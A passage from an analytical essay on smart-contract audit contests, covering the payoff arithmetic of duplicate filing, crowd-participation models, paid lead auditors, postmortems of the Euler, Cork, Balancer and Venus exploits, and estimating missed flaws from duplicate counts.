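If no one else has found the flaw, r would have to exceed 1 for filing twice to gain points, so it never does. The threshold is 0.75 with one rival and 0.67 with two, and it keeps falling toward 0.5 as the number of rivals grows. Both 0.85 and 0.9 are above 0.75, so filing twice gains points as soon as one other person has found the flaw.

Drastic Watermelon (2025) reached the same result with worked examples in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, published by the audit firm yAudit. At r = 0.9 and with one rival, a researcher gets 4.5 points for filing a high once and 5.4 for filing it twice. At r = 0.85, the figures are 4.25 and 4.82. More copies can earn more, and the largest gain at r = 0.9 is about 1.24 points on a high, with two rivals and three or four copies. Code4rena also used 0.9 originally, and its move to 0.85 cut the largest possible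 gain by about 40 percent.

HackenProof nevertheless tells researchers that reporting an issue from several accounts earns no extra money. Its worked example divides the reward by the number of finders and then by that number again, a harsher reduction than on the other platforms. Under this formula, a researcher who files twice loses points if one rival reports the same issue, but gains slightly with two rivals and substantially with three or more.

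Because points only determine shares of a pot, the attack is somewhat more profitable in dollars than in points. Suppose two people find the same high-severity flaw in a contest with a $100,000 pot, and the other flaws add up to 30 points. At r = 0.85, each earns about $11,000. If one of them files twice, that person gets about $12,900 and the honest rival gets about $6,500. Their combined payout falls by about $2,700, which goes to people who found other flaws, because the extra report reduces the total number of points and makes each one worth more.

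If a contest has only one serious flaw, the decay doesn't protect against duplicate filing at all. The finders split the whole pot however few points the flaw carries, so a researcher with one rival can raise their share from a half to two thirds by filing twice. A sole finder loses nothing by doing so. No choice of r fixes this, because the flaw's point value cancels out of each share.

### Rules that would remove the gain

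If each point had a fixed price, a platform could stop people from gaining by filing twice, but only by cutting each finder's reward at least in half whenever another report arrived. Two shares would then never be worth more than one had been. In *Argus*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) study this problem in rewards for reporting pirated films and software, and show that any rule that removes the gain from extra identities must reduce rewards exponentially as the number of reports grows. One such rule from earlier work pays each of n people c × 2^(1−n), where c is the reward for a sole finder.

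For a high-severity flaw, that rule would pay two finders 5 points each and three finders 2.5 each, both slightly more than Code4rena does. It becomes much harsher with more finders, paying five finders 0.63 points each and ten finders 0.02 each. Six finders of a high-severity flaw would together earn less than the sole finder of a medium-severity one, whereas at Code4rena it takes nine finders for the total to fall that low.

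Argus also splits the reward among informers and pays earlier ones more. In its example of a $1 million campaign with 20 informers, the first gets $100,000, the fifth $6,250 and the tenth $196.

Another system, TrueBit, pays people to check computations done outside a blockchain. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the person who performs a computation has no incentive to claim the same reward more than once. But Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, point out that when rewards fall exponentially with the number of claimants, people can hardly predict whether taking part will pay. Audit contestants face the same uncertainty.

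A smaller penalty for duplicates is more predictable but easier to exploit. AgentArena's *Reward Distribution* describes contests between AI agents in which a high-severity finding starts with a weight of 16 and loses 1 for each duplicate, after which the finders split the reward equally. An operator with one rival who files the same flaw twice raises its share of the weight from 7.5 to 9.3, a gain of 24 percent. At Code4rena, filing twice gains the operator 13 percent in points. An operator with no rivals loses 6 percent by filing twice at AgentArena, against 15 percent at Code4rena.

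Prizes for rank have a similar weakness. Code4rena pays for the three best QA reports, so one person with two accounts could win two of the prizes. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) replayed records from part of a contest that aimed to speed up a defence against quantum computers, and found that one period's winner could have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 by splitting the work between two identities. They recommend paying for the amount by which each submission improves on the best one so far, so that splitting work between identities earns nothing extra. That works if each accepted improvement becomes public at once and everyone builds on it. But reports in an audit contest stay private during the search, so two people can honestly find the same bug.

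### Identity checks and the risk of guessing wrong

Someone who wants to file twice has to guess whether anyone else has found the flaw. At r = 0.85, filing a high twice gains 0.57 points if there is one rival and loses 1.5 if there is none. If those are the only two possibilities, the researcher would need to be at least 73 percent sure of the rival to gain on average. Code4rena's bonus for selected reports adds to the risk, because a sole finder who files twice drops from 13 points to under 10. If the judge is equally likely to select any of the reports, the required confidence rises to 89 percent.

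Drastic Watermelon notes that duplicates are easier to predict for mistakes that contestants have seen many times before. But reports of those mistakes pay little. If nine rivals report the same high-severity flaw, filing it twice at r = 0.85 raises a researcher's points from 0.23 to 0.36. At the Numoen price of $1,355 per point, the gain is about $170, which is little for the work of maintaining a second identity. The attack becomes more attractive when a platform sorts reports while the contest is still open, because researchers can then learn that a rival has reported the same flaw before they file again.

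Platforms can also check who is behind an account, since a second passport is harder to get than a second email address. In one contest, Immunefi required a copy of a passport or other government ID and proof of address. Code4rena reserved the right to demand identity verification from any user, for example after suspicious activity. Its judges also reject all reports that look like direct copies of each other, so a cheater has to write the same finding in two different styles. Drastic Watermelon adds that platforms keep every submission and message, so they can investigate a suspicious pair of accounts long after the contest.

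Drastic Watermelon gives no example of anyone getting caught, and the calculation doesn't measure how often people try. But it shows that the platforms depend more on identity checks than their descriptions of the formula suggest.

However, identity checks don't stop friends from sharing a finding, because each friend is a real person. CERT/CC has observed people in bounty programmes passing their reports to others before submitting them, so that several people could report the same flaw and possibly share a larger payout. Under the contest formula, such a group gains in the same cases as one person with several accounts.

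### Teams, common mistakes and deep flaws

Code4rena also wanted the formula to encourage teamwork, and counts all reports of a flaw from one team as a single report. If two researchers are the only ones to find a high-severity flaw, they get 8.5 points between them by filing separately and 10 by filing as a team. If an outsider has found it too, they get 4.82 points separately and only 4.25 as a team. Filing as a team therefore earns more only when nobody else finds the flaw. Working together may still help people find flaws by combining their knowledge of the code.

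Some groups cooperate without registering as a team. Members of Kupia, an auditing group, first send their findings to the group's own website. A designated person then improves the reports, merges duplicates and submits them to the contest. Merging earns the group more than separate reports would if only its members found the flaw, but less if outsiders found it too.

The formula strongly favours searching difficult parts of the code and trying unusual attacks over looking for well-known mistakes. At r = 0.85, a high that only one person finds pays that person 43 times as much as each person gets for a high that ten people find, so a 2.3 percent chance of finding the first is worth as much as a guaranteed share of the second. This fits the zkSync contest, where four of the winner's five highs were unique. Common mistakes are still worth reporting if they take only an hour to find and write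 up, so many researchers presumably look for both common and unusual bugs.

In 2024, Code4rena added two bonuses, each worth 10 percent of the pool for serious flaws. The Hunter bonus goes to the person or team with the best record of finding flaws that drew fewer than five reports. The Gatherer bonus goes to whoever finds the largest share of the valid flaws, with high-severity flaws weighted more heavily. A high-severity flaw counts the same toward the Gatherer bonus whether one person reports it or 20 do. This gives the strongest contestants a reason to review all of the code and report even the obvious flaws, but it gives no such reason to anyone who has no chance of coming first.

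Platforms have also tried to have common flaws reported early, before researchers spend time on them. For a while, Code4rena began each contest with a one-hour race between automated tools. It shared the best tool's report with everyone and stopped paying for the flaws in it. Code4rena's *Rolling triage* describes a format with weekly rounds, in which researchers could see the issues from the previous round. This was meant to get them to submit the easy flaws early and then look for others.

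Bounty platforms such as HackerOne sometimes also lower the reputation of people who submit duplicates. A theoretical model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* suggests that such penalties can backfire because researchers spend time checking their reports instead of searching for flaws. The company loses most when it is bad at finding flaws itself and when duplicates are rare or cost little to process. However, the model treats duplicates and invalid reports as the same problem, and contest researchers can't check whether a rival has privately reported the same flaw. Sponsors may do better to invest in faster sorting, which helps in the model whenever the technology is cheap enough.

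## Whether a larger crowd finds more severe flaws

Contest platforms advertise how many people will look at the code. Tong describes the benefit as having "as many eyes on code as possible", which echoes the programmer Eric Raymond's line that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. This is plausible because people have different skills, and one may notice what the others missed. But each additional participant also lowers what the others can expect to earn, so some will stay away. A larger crowd helps the sponsor only if the newcomers find more than those who stayed away would have found.

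### Who decides to search

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models this decision. A sponsor invites n people to look for a single flaw and offers a prize V. Each person knows how much time and other work they would give up to search, but not how much the others would. Anyone who searches has a chance q of finding the flaw, independently of everyone else. If several people find it, the sponsor picks one at random to receive the prize. A contest would split the prize instead, but finders get the same amount on average either way, so the model also fits a contest on code with one serious flaw.

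People search if their cost is below some threshold c*. Let F(c*) be the probability that a person's cost is below it. Each invitee then finds the flaw with probability qF(c*), and all n of them miss it with probability (1 − qF(c*))^n. The chance that at least one person finds it is

1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n.

A person whose cost is exactly c* expects to break even, so the threshold, c*, equals the prize multiplied by a searcher's chance of winning it. When the sponsor invites more people, that chance falls and the threshold falls with it, so some people who would have searched in a smaller group no longer do.

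This can make a larger group less likely to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, most people have costs close to the value of the prize, and inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance of success from 31.1 to 29.2 percent. The chance starts to rise again with a fifth invitee. The drop is small, though, and the example assumes that everyone who searches will find the flaw. Gersbach and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on costs, inviting more people always helps if the flaw is hard enough to find, so sponsors who worry about subtle flaws can mostly ignore this problem.

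Inviting more people raises the chance of finding a flaw only up to a limit. Suppose the prize is $100,000, search costs are spread evenly between $25,000 and $125,000, and each searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw. The chance that someone finds it is 48 percent with ten invitees, 74 percent with 100 and 79 percent with 1,000. It never reaches 80 percent, because the number of people who actually search levels off as the crowd grows. The limit disappears only if searching costs some people nothing, for example because they enjoy the work or want the reputation.

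*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) has a related result for bounties. In its model, hackers choose how hard to work rather than whether to take part, and each works less when more rivals are looking for the same kind of flaw. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which builds on that model, points out that in its main version a hacker's best level of effort does not depend on how hard rivals work, though it does in an appendix version that describes the race differently.

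### Hard flaws in a very large crowd

In a very large crowd, only people whose costs are close to the minimum search. If c is the cost of the cheapest search and μ is the expected number of people who find the flaw, then μ solves

q(1 − e^(−μ))/μ = c/V,

and the chance of success is 1 − e^(−μ). Suppose the cheapest search costs $1,000. With a $50,000 prize, the right-hand side is 0.02. The table shows the results for that prize and for one twice as large.

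| Chance that one searcher finds the flaw | Searchers, $50,000 prize | Success, $50,000 prize | Searchers, $100,000 prize | Success, $100,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 99% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 89% | 99 | 99% |
| 3% | 29 | 58% | 94 | 94% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 80 | 80% |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If a searcher has a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw, even one with no rivals would expect to win only $1,000 of the $50,000 prize. The search also costs $1,000, so nobody expects to gain by looking, however many people the sponsor invites. The hardest flaws therefore attract the fewest searchers, although they need the most because each searcher is likely to miss them.

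A larger prize therefore helps most with flaws for which the current prize is slightly too small. Doubling it raises the chance of success from 89 to 99 percent for the 5 percent flaw, but from zero to 80 percent for the 2 percent flaw. Gersbach and colleagues also derive the best prize for the sponsor. If a flaw would cost the sponsor $1 million and the cheapest search still costs $1,000, their formula gives about $80,000 for a 5 percent flaw and $256,000 for a 1 percent flaw. Contest sponsors can't use the formula directly because they don't know in advance how hard their flaws are to find. Contests base rewards on a flaw's harm rather than its difficulty, although they partly make up for this by paying more for flaws that few people find.

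These figures apply only if everyone knows the flaw exists. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, each flaw exists with some probability. If that probability is 50 percent, a $50,000 prize attracts no more searchers than a $25,000 prize for a flaw known to exist. The crowd's chance of finding a 5 percent flaw, if it exists, then falls from 89 to 37 percent.

The figures are also based on the assumption that each flaw needs a separate search, which is often too pessimistic. Gersbach and colleagues describe an extension in which one search gives a person a chance at every flaw in the code. Easy flaws then attract people who may also find a hard one. This probably helps people find subtle mistakes that a careful reader could notice while looking for common ones, but it helps much less with a flaw that takes a week of deliberate study.

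### One prize or several

In the model, a single prize gives the best chance of success for a fixed total of prize money. Sponsors may still prefer to offer two, because they pay the second prize only if a second person finds the flaw.

Suppose finding a flaw is worth $200,000 to a sponsor who invites two people to search. Their search costs are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and anyone who searches will find the flaw. With one prize of $100,000, someone finds the flaw 89 percent of the time, and the sponsor gains about $88,900 on average after paying the prize. If the sponsor splits the money into prizes of $75,000 and $25,000, the chance of success drops to 84 percent, but the average gain rises to $96,000.

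A smaller single prize would have had the same effect, so a sponsor who can choose the amount freely never needs the second prize. When a flaw is dangerous enough, the full single prize is also best for the sponsor.

### Three years of Code4rena reports

Consensys Diligence, an audit firm, tested the claim "more people more findings" on about three years of Code4rena reports. For each contest, it calculated the smallest group of researchers who together had reported every finding with a named author. In the Numoen contest, this group would have to include hansfriese, the only person to report the high-severity flaw, and the other researcher who was the only one to report a particular medium-severity flaw.

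The average number of researchers with findings almost doubled over the period, growing by about 1.2 a month, but the smallest covering group stayed about the same size. Consensys Diligence calls this a strong sign that sponsors could spend their money more efficiently.

The additional people may still have been useful, because nobody knows before the contest who will be in the covering group, and a larger crowd is more likely to include them. The number of flaws also limits the size of the group, since covering seven findings never takes more than seven people. If the number of flaws per contest stayed roughly level, the group had little room to grow.

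A second analysis, by Consensys Diligence, comes closer to a choice sponsors could make. It treated each contest as a match and ranked researchers with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating game players. It gave 9 points to a high-severity flaw, 3 to a medium and 1 to anything less, then added the researchers in each contest one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. The value of the findings rose quickly and then flattened, and most contests had many more researchers than it took to reach that point. The curve flattened later in larger contests. Removing the best researchers reduced the value most, but the rest of the crowd still accounted for a fair amount of it.

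The study also measured how much each of the ten highest-ranked researchers found that nobody else did. These unique findings averaged 8.9 percent of a contest's value per researcher (95 percent confidence interval 7.1 to 10.8). In a contest whose findings total 100 points, that is about one high-severity flaw that the sponsor would have missed if that researcher had not taken part.

The true average is probably a little lower. The published code leaves out contests in which the researcher had no credited finding, including any they searched without success. The ranking also comes from the same contests, so luck helped some of the ten get onto the list. Consensys Diligence instead suspects that the true average is higher, because it had barely tuned the ranking and a better one might have picked stronger people.

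The study lists other limits too. Code4rena did not always name who submitted minor findings, and the points don't reflect how much money each flaw endangered. The study doesn't compare contests with private audits or bounties, or examine the effect of larger prize pots. It also covers only reported flaws, so it can't measure how many the crowd missed. Consensys Diligence concludes that the claim is accurate enough, but that choosing people by skill might give sponsors more for their money.

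### What 896 people found

*Shuttle* (Xue, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that drew a much larger crowd, but does not name the project. The contest ended in November 2026 and had a $50,000 pot. In total, 896 researchers submitted reports, and the judges confirmed 8 high-severity and 64 medium-severity flaws.

Only 13 of the 896 entrants reported one particular high-severity flaw. It let any trader make a pool of deposited funds rebalance itself repeatedly, draining 14 to 34 percent of the depositors' money within ten transactions. The size of the crowd mattered for rare finds like this one. If only 50 of the 896, chosen at random, had taken part, there would have been a 47 percent chance that none of the 13 was among them. With 150, the chance would have been 9 percent. No entrant found all eight high-severity flaws, and the best found six.

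The reason so many entrants came is less clear. The pot averaged $56 per entrant, and third place earned $1,136. The Crowdsearch model implies that money alone could attract 896 searchers only if the cheapest searches cost $56 or less. Some entrants were presumably building a reputation, but very cheap searches are also possible now. Xue and colleagues built the AI system that came third, and in their tests a scan cost an average of $4.92 per project in computing fees, not counting the work of developing the system or checking its findings.

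When searching takes little effort, hard-to-find flaws are more worth looking for, which should help sponsors. However, in the model, people succeed or fail independently. If hundreds of contestants rely on the same few AI models, they are likely to miss the same flaws, and the contest effectively has fewer independent searchers than contestants.

Larger prize pools don't reliably bring larger crowds either. *SPECA* reports that the Fusaka contest offered $2 million for a four-week search of 11 programs that run Ethereum and received 366 submissions. That is fewer than half the number of people who submitted reports in the $50,000 contest, probably because few people understand Ethereum's software well enough to search it.

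### Researchers move on to new targets

Sponsors also have to compete with one another for researchers' time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, using records up to February 2016. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. This may be because larger crowds find more bugs, or because software with many bugs attracts more researchers. The data also consist of rewards, so they probably omit people who searched and found nothing.

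Maillart and colleagues' findings on individual researchers are more informative. Within any one programme, a researcher's expected payoff fell with each bug found, because the chance of finding another dropped faster than the rewards grew. For researchers who moved between programmes, the expected payoff kept rising slightly. They argue that each person has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs that these reveal, and then runs out of ideas.

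Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. By the time a programme was ten times as old, its rate of discovery had typically fallen to about 40 percent of its earlier level. New launches also drew people away from existing programmes. In the study's basic regression, each additional launch in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit newcomers to a programme instead of trying harder to keep people who have already done well in it.

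A contest suits this pattern because it pays for the early burst of discoveries and then ends. But every contest is new when it opens, so contests running at the same time compete directly for researchers. In August 2024, Len counted ten running at once on the five main platforms. The last four on one platform averaged 5,342 lines of code and ran concurrently for two or three weeks. Len points out that no leading researcher could examine all ten properly, and worries that some would get reports only from beginners. In the Consensys Diligence figures, a single top researcher contributes about 9 percent of a contest's value that nobody else does, so a sponsor could lose about that much if one stays away.

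A bigger crowd also takes up more of the developers' time. The lead developer of a well-known project told Len that they had spent most of their working hours for two weeks answering contestants' questions.

### Paying for skilled attention

Some platforms responded by paying strong researchers to commit. Exclusive contracts are the weakest way to do this. Tong says platforms offer top researchers fees or guaranteed bookings to stay away from competitors, but these deals don't oblige anyone to enter a particular contest or work hard on it. Tong advises asking how many hours a week each named researcher will work, which is sensible even though Tong competes with these platforms.

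Sherlock's paid leads involved a firmer commitment. When Sherlock launched its contests, it complained that existing ones didn't guarantee that skilled people would take part or how much time they would spend. It decided to pay one researcher or team, the lead, like a private auditor and let everyone else compete for a pot. Under Sherlock's *Security Expert Guide* (2022), the top 10 percent of its leaderboard could become leads, who were guaranteed $10,000 per week of auditing. Under its *Lead Senior Watson Selection Process*, the job goes to the highest-ranked eligible person who expresses interest within 72 hours. The lead also helps with judging and checks the developers' fixes.

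Sherlock's draft *Potential judging setup* splits the $75,000 cost of a contest into $50,000 for the pot, $20,000 for senior researchers, $3,500 for judging and $1,500 for Sherlock. The sponsor would spend 27 percent of its money on the lead's work, while even a top-ten researcher adds about 9 percent of a contest's value in unique findings. The comparison is rough because a lead also finds flaws that others report and does work that contestants don't.

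In the earlier worked example, adding $20,000 to the $50,000 prize would raise the chance of finding a 3 percent flaw from 58 to 82 percent. To match that, a lead paid the same $20,000 would need a 57 percent chance of finding the flaw, even if the crowd kept searching just as hard. For a 1 percent flaw, though, neither prize attracts anyone, and the lead may be the only person looking. Paid leads therefore make the most sense for difficult code that contestants would otherwise skip.

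If the lead also competes for the prize, other people have less reason to search. Gersbach and colleagues show that adding an expert can lower the overall chance of success if the expert isn't good enough to make up for the people who drop out. This makes the ranking important. But according to Sherlock, researchers could decide at any time before a contest ended that it would not count towards their ranking, so someone who was doing badly could protect their position by opting out.

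A fixed fee also pays for effort that the sponsor can't see. Under Sherlock's *Fix Review Process*, a lead who isn't available to check the repairs loses 25 percent of the fee. That absence is easy to verify, but it is much harder to tell whether a lead who reported little searched carefully. Sponsors have the same problem with private auditors, although an established firm has more of a reputation to lose.

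Invited contests exclude most of the crowd. Code4rena limited its version to the highest-ranking researchers who signed up within 48 hours, and presented it as an option for projects that could not afford an open contest. With fewer rivals, each invitee has more reason to work hard. An invited contest can match a much larger crowd if the invitees are good enough. Ten people who each have a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw will together find it 89 percent of the time, about as often as the 45 searchers with a 5 percent chance each in the worked example.

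The risk is that rankings measure past success, usually on other kinds of code. Tong says that previously unknown researchers regularly outperform established ones in open contests, and Maillart and colleagues favour newcomers for a similar reason. Gersbach and colleagues find that admitting only the people most likely to succeed can raise or lower the chance of finding a flaw, depending on who is left out. An invited contest is probably a reasonable choice for a small budget, but a sponsor who can afford both would do better to follow it with an open one. Len, whose own firm does audits, recommends spending at most half of the initial security budget on contest prizes and the rest on an audit firm.

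*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* proposes attracting searchers more cheaply by planting a flaw in the code and offering a prize for it. The planted flaw gives people a better chance of being paid, and they may find real flaws while they look for it. The paper proves that one planted flaw is enough to get the full benefit. Planting a flaw helps most when the budget is low, when real flaws are likely to exist, or when the sponsor would pay a lot to find them.

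In the worked example, nobody searches for the 2 percent flaw if it carries the entire $50,000. If the sponsor moves half of the money to a planted flaw that every searcher is sure to find, about 38 people search, and the chance that one of them finds the real flaw rises from zero to 54 percent. This again assumes that one search covers everything. But a researcher who found the planted flaw early could stop, so the sponsor would have to hide it where people would find it only by reading the difficult parts of the code.

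## What thefts after review reveal about missed flaws

Contest reports list only the flaws that reviewers found. The best evidence about flaws that reviewers miss comes from postmortems, the accounts that projects and auditors publish after a theft. Both have reputations to protect, so their accounts often differ.

When thieves rob a reviewed project, at least one of four things has usually gone wrong. The reviewers may have examined the code and missed the flaw. The developers may have changed the code after the review. The flaw may have been outside the review's scope, for example in another contract, a setting or the way the project guarded its keys. Or someone may have reported the flaw, but the sponsor or the reviewers dismissed it or graded it too low. One theft can have several of these causes, because different reviewers see different versions and parts of the code.

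| Theft | Loss | What went wrong in review |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, March 2023 | $197 million | Developers added the flaw after earlier reviews, and the reviewer of the new code missed it |
| Cork, May 2025 | About $12 million | Most reviewers did not have the flawed contract in scope, and the one who apparently did missed the flaw |
| Balancer, November 2025 | About $121 million | Early reviews predated the flaw, a later one reported it without a grade, and another excluded the file |
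| Venus, March 2026 | About $2 million | A contest reported the flaw and the project left it unfixed |

### Euler: six auditors, one of whom checked the upgrade

Euler was a lending market where borrowers deposited collateral. If a loan grew too large for its collateral, anyone could repay it and take the collateral at a discount. This process, called liquidation, normally protects lenders.

In 2022 Euler added a function that let users donate part of their deposits to its reserves. The function did not check whether the donor could still cover their debts. Nightingale (2024) explains in *How did the Euler Finance hack happen?* that an attacker used borrowed money to build up a large deposit and a large debt, then donated enough of the deposit to make the account insolvent. Euler's liquidation discount grew with the insolvency, so the attacker could liquidate their own account and receive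 collateral worth more than the debt.

*Euler Finance*, an article on the anonymously written crypto-theft site Rekt, counts six auditors. One of them, Omniscia, told CryptoPotato that the donation function was outside the scope of all its reviews and that another firm had approved it. That firm, Sherlock, accepted responsibility. In July 2022 its reviewer, WatchPug, had examined the upgrade that added the function and missed the flaw. The other auditors could not have caught it if they never saw the new function. Sherlock also said that the attack was technically possible even before the upgrade. If so, some of the earlier reviewers missed a flaw too.

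The function was live for eight months while Euler offered a bounty of up to $1 million. The thief took $197 million. *How an elite team pressured a hacker to return $200 million* (Roberts, 2023) describes how the money came back.

### Cork: a dispute over who was meant to check the code

Cork offers protection against an asset losing its expected value. It issues two kinds of token, Cover Tokens and Depeg Swaps, and anyone who holds a matching pair can redeem it for the underlying asset, in this case wstETH, a token backed by ether. The attacker exploited two separate flaws to obtain 3,761 of each.

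One flaw was in how Cork set prices when an old market expired and a new one opened. Cork Protocol's *May 28 2025 Exploit Post-Mortem* (2025) explains that the new price depended on the average annual cost of protection implied by earlier trades. A Depeg Swap that costs 0.02 implies an annual cost of 2 percent if it has a year left, but 17,520 percent if it has an hour left. The attacker bought about 2.5 Depeg Swaps minutes before expiry. Hardly anyone else had traded, so this purchase dominated the average, and the new market opened with Cover Tokens priced at almost nothing. The attacker bought nearly 3,761 of them for about 0.000003 wstETH.

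The other flaw was in Cork's hook, a contract that the exchange Uniswap runs as part of a trade. The hook did not properly check who was calling it, so the attacker's contract could make it release the Depeg Swaps. Cork had built the hook on code from Uniswap. Uniswap's developers added a caller check to that code on February 6, 2025, almost a month before Cork opened to the public, but Cork kept the older version.

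According to Cork Protocol, none of its audits flagged the missing check. Sherlock examined the initial code in September 2024, Quantstamp and Runtime Verification followed in October, and Cantina reviewed the hook and some related contracts in December. Cork also used formal verification (mathematical proof that code obeys stated rules) and offered a $100,000 bounty. Its vaults held $32 million at their peak.

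The reviewers gave a different account. Rekt's *Cork Protocol* finds that at least three of the four firms did not have the hook in scope, and quotes Sherlock saying it had not audited that contract. Cork calls Sherlock's review a "full protocol audit of initial codebase". Both statements can be true if the hook was added or changed after that review. Cork lists work on the hook only for Cantina, so Cantina seems to have missed the flaw, although Rekt considered the scope of Cantina's review unclear. Rekt's *After the Post-Mortem* describes a public fight among the firms, including leaked scope documents.

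A depositor who read that Cork had passed four audits could not have known any of this. A list of who had reviewed which version of each file would have shown that few people, possibly only one team, had checked the hook. Cork now plans several full audits of the version it runs.

### Balancer: a rounding error with no known use

Balancer runs pools of assets that people can trade against. Some pools hold assets of nearly equal value, and before each trade the code multiplies the amount by an exchange rate and rounds down. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), who work at the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give an example in which 17 units at a rate of about 1.058 should become 17.98 but become 17. Losing a fraction of the smallest unit doesn't matter on an ordinary trade. But the attacker first drained a pool until it held only about 18 units of an asset, and at that size the same rounding removes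 more than 5 percent of the amount. Balancer let users bundle many trades and settle at the end, so the attacker could exploit the rounding many times in one bundle.

Vora and colleagues put the loss at over $121 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at more than $125 million, including losses from projects that had copied Balancer's code. Owners reportedly recovered about $45 million of that.

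OpenZeppelin had audited Balancer before the flaw existed, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025). Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes three reviews the firm did in 2021. The code it examined in April did not contain the flaw but had similar rounding problems, so the firm wrote Balancer a guide to rounding. In October, while reviewing a different type of pool, the firm reported the flaw itself, but could not determine whether it was exploitable there and marked it "undetermined severity". In September 2022 the firm reviewed the pools that the attacker later drained, but the scope explicitly excluded the mathematical library involved.

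Trail of Bits has an interest in showing that it gave a warning, but it also admits that it did not understand how dangerous the flaw was. An audit contest might have handled the same observation worse. Code4rena's rules treat rounding errors as low severity, and a researcher who could not demonstrate a loss would have earned very little for reporting one. Requiring a demonstration is reasonable for deciding who gets paid but not for deciding what to repair, because correcting the direction of rounding before launch takes little work and attackers have years to find a way to exploit the mistake.

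Grades also become outdated. In 2021, few people in the industry considered rounding a serious risk. In 2023, thieves used a rounding flaw to empty the lending project Hundred Finance, and the same flaw was later used against several others, including Sonne Finance in 2024. Trail of Bits graded Balancer's code "Moderate" in 2021, but it now grades code without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak". It also advises developers to update their tests after every new kind of theft. Developers could revisit old audit reports at the same time, since the warning about Balancer's rounding had been in one for four years.

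### Venus: a contest finding that the project rejected

Venus is a lending market that limits how much of each asset people can deposit as collateral. Its cap for THE, a little-traded token, was 14.5 million tokens. The code checked the cap when someone made a normal deposit, but not when someone transferred tokens directly to the contract. Such a transfer, known as a donation, raised the value of every existing deposit.

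Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* describes nine months of preparation. By March 15, 2026, the attacker held deposits equal to 84 percent of the cap, which was within the rules. Six accounts then donated about 36 million THE, and most of the added value went to the attacker, who owned most of the deposits. The attacker borrowed other assets, used some to buy more THE and donated that too, which increased both the size of the collateral and its price. At the peak, the collateral was 3.67 times the cap and the loans totaled about $14.9 million.

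When the buying stopped, the price collapsed. BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026) counts 254 automated traders who competed to liquidate the position, but too few people wanted to buy THE, and about $2.15 million of debt remained unpaid. BlockSec calculates that the attacker lost about $4.7 million in the visible transactions, though they may have profited elsewhere by betting that the price would fall.

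A submission to a Code4rena contest had described this method in May 2023. Rekt's *Venus Protocol* identifies it as M-10, the tenth medium-severity finding, and says it included a working proof of concept. The Block's *Venus Protocol left with roughly $2M in bad debt after exploit* reports that the Venus team disputed the finding, arguing that donations were supported behaviour with no negative side effects. So the researchers had found the flaw, and the published report listed it as valid. But a judge only decides how the prize pot is divided, and the sponsor can leave the code unchanged.

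The contest also covered a different Venus product, Isolated Pools, from the one that was attacked, the Core Pool. Both had the same weakness, but Venus would have had to apply the finding to code outside the contest's scope to benefit from it. Venus got a second warning in February 2025, when a similar donation attack on its ZKSync deployment left it with a net loss of about $717,000. It now accepts that it should have treated any way around a safety limit as dangerous, whether or not anyone could show an attack at the time.

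A sponsor could make such dismissals harder by publishing a response to every valid finding and, for each one it leaves unfixed, giving a reason and naming a person responsible. Code4rena's mitigation reviews check the repairs a sponsor has made, so they do not help if the sponsor decides nothing needs repair.

### Stolen keys, and the flaws thieves prefer

Code review has little chance of preventing some of the largest thefts. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. According to Vora and colleagues, the thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which made the software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, and altered what the staff were signing. Runtime Verification describes two thefts from 2026, in which Kelp DAO lost $292 million that depended on a single key and Drift lost $285 million after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people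 who approved its transactions.

These three thefts took nearly $2 billion, about six times as much as the four described above. They are not a representative sample, but a sponsor that spends its whole security budget on contests for contract code does nothing to reduce these risks. A contest could also cover keys and procedures, though inviting strangers to deceive employees would create other problems.

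Even within contract code, contests may find different flaws from the ones attackers exploit. In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared high-severity flaws from 113 Code4rena contests held between April 2021 and June 2022 with flaws that attackers or bounty hunters found in live contracts in the first half of 2022. They excluded flaws that automated tools could in principle detect, about a fifth of each group, which left 271 from contests and 35 from live contracts.

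| Type of flaw | Share of contest flaws | Share of flaws in live code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in financial calculations | 27% | 9% |
| Wrongly assuming that an identifier is unique | 16% | 3% |
| Reaching a restricted function by an unguarded route | 9% | 23% |
| Manipulating a price that the contract relies on | 6% | 34% |

Reviewers may catch most calculation errors before launch but miss many ways to manipulate prices. In support of this, 75 percent of the price manipulation flaws in contests had only one finder, compared with about 54 percent of flaws of all types. The attackers at Cork and Venus also distorted prices through their own trades. But thieves may prefer price manipulation because it pays quickly, and many of the live contracts may never have been in a contest. The second group has only 35 flaws, so its percentages are imprecise.

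Some calculation errors also get through review. Zhang and colleagues mention one at the lending market Compound that survived nine rounds of auditing, as well as formal verification, and cost over $80 million.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Sponsors can use duplicate reports to estimate what a contest missed before a thief finds it. If most flaws have many finders, the crowd has probably found nearly everything it is able to find. If most have only one finder, the crowd was lucky to find many of them and has probably missed others like them.

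The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f1 flaws had exactly one finder and f2 had exactly two, the number of unseen flaws is at least about

f1² / (2 × f2).

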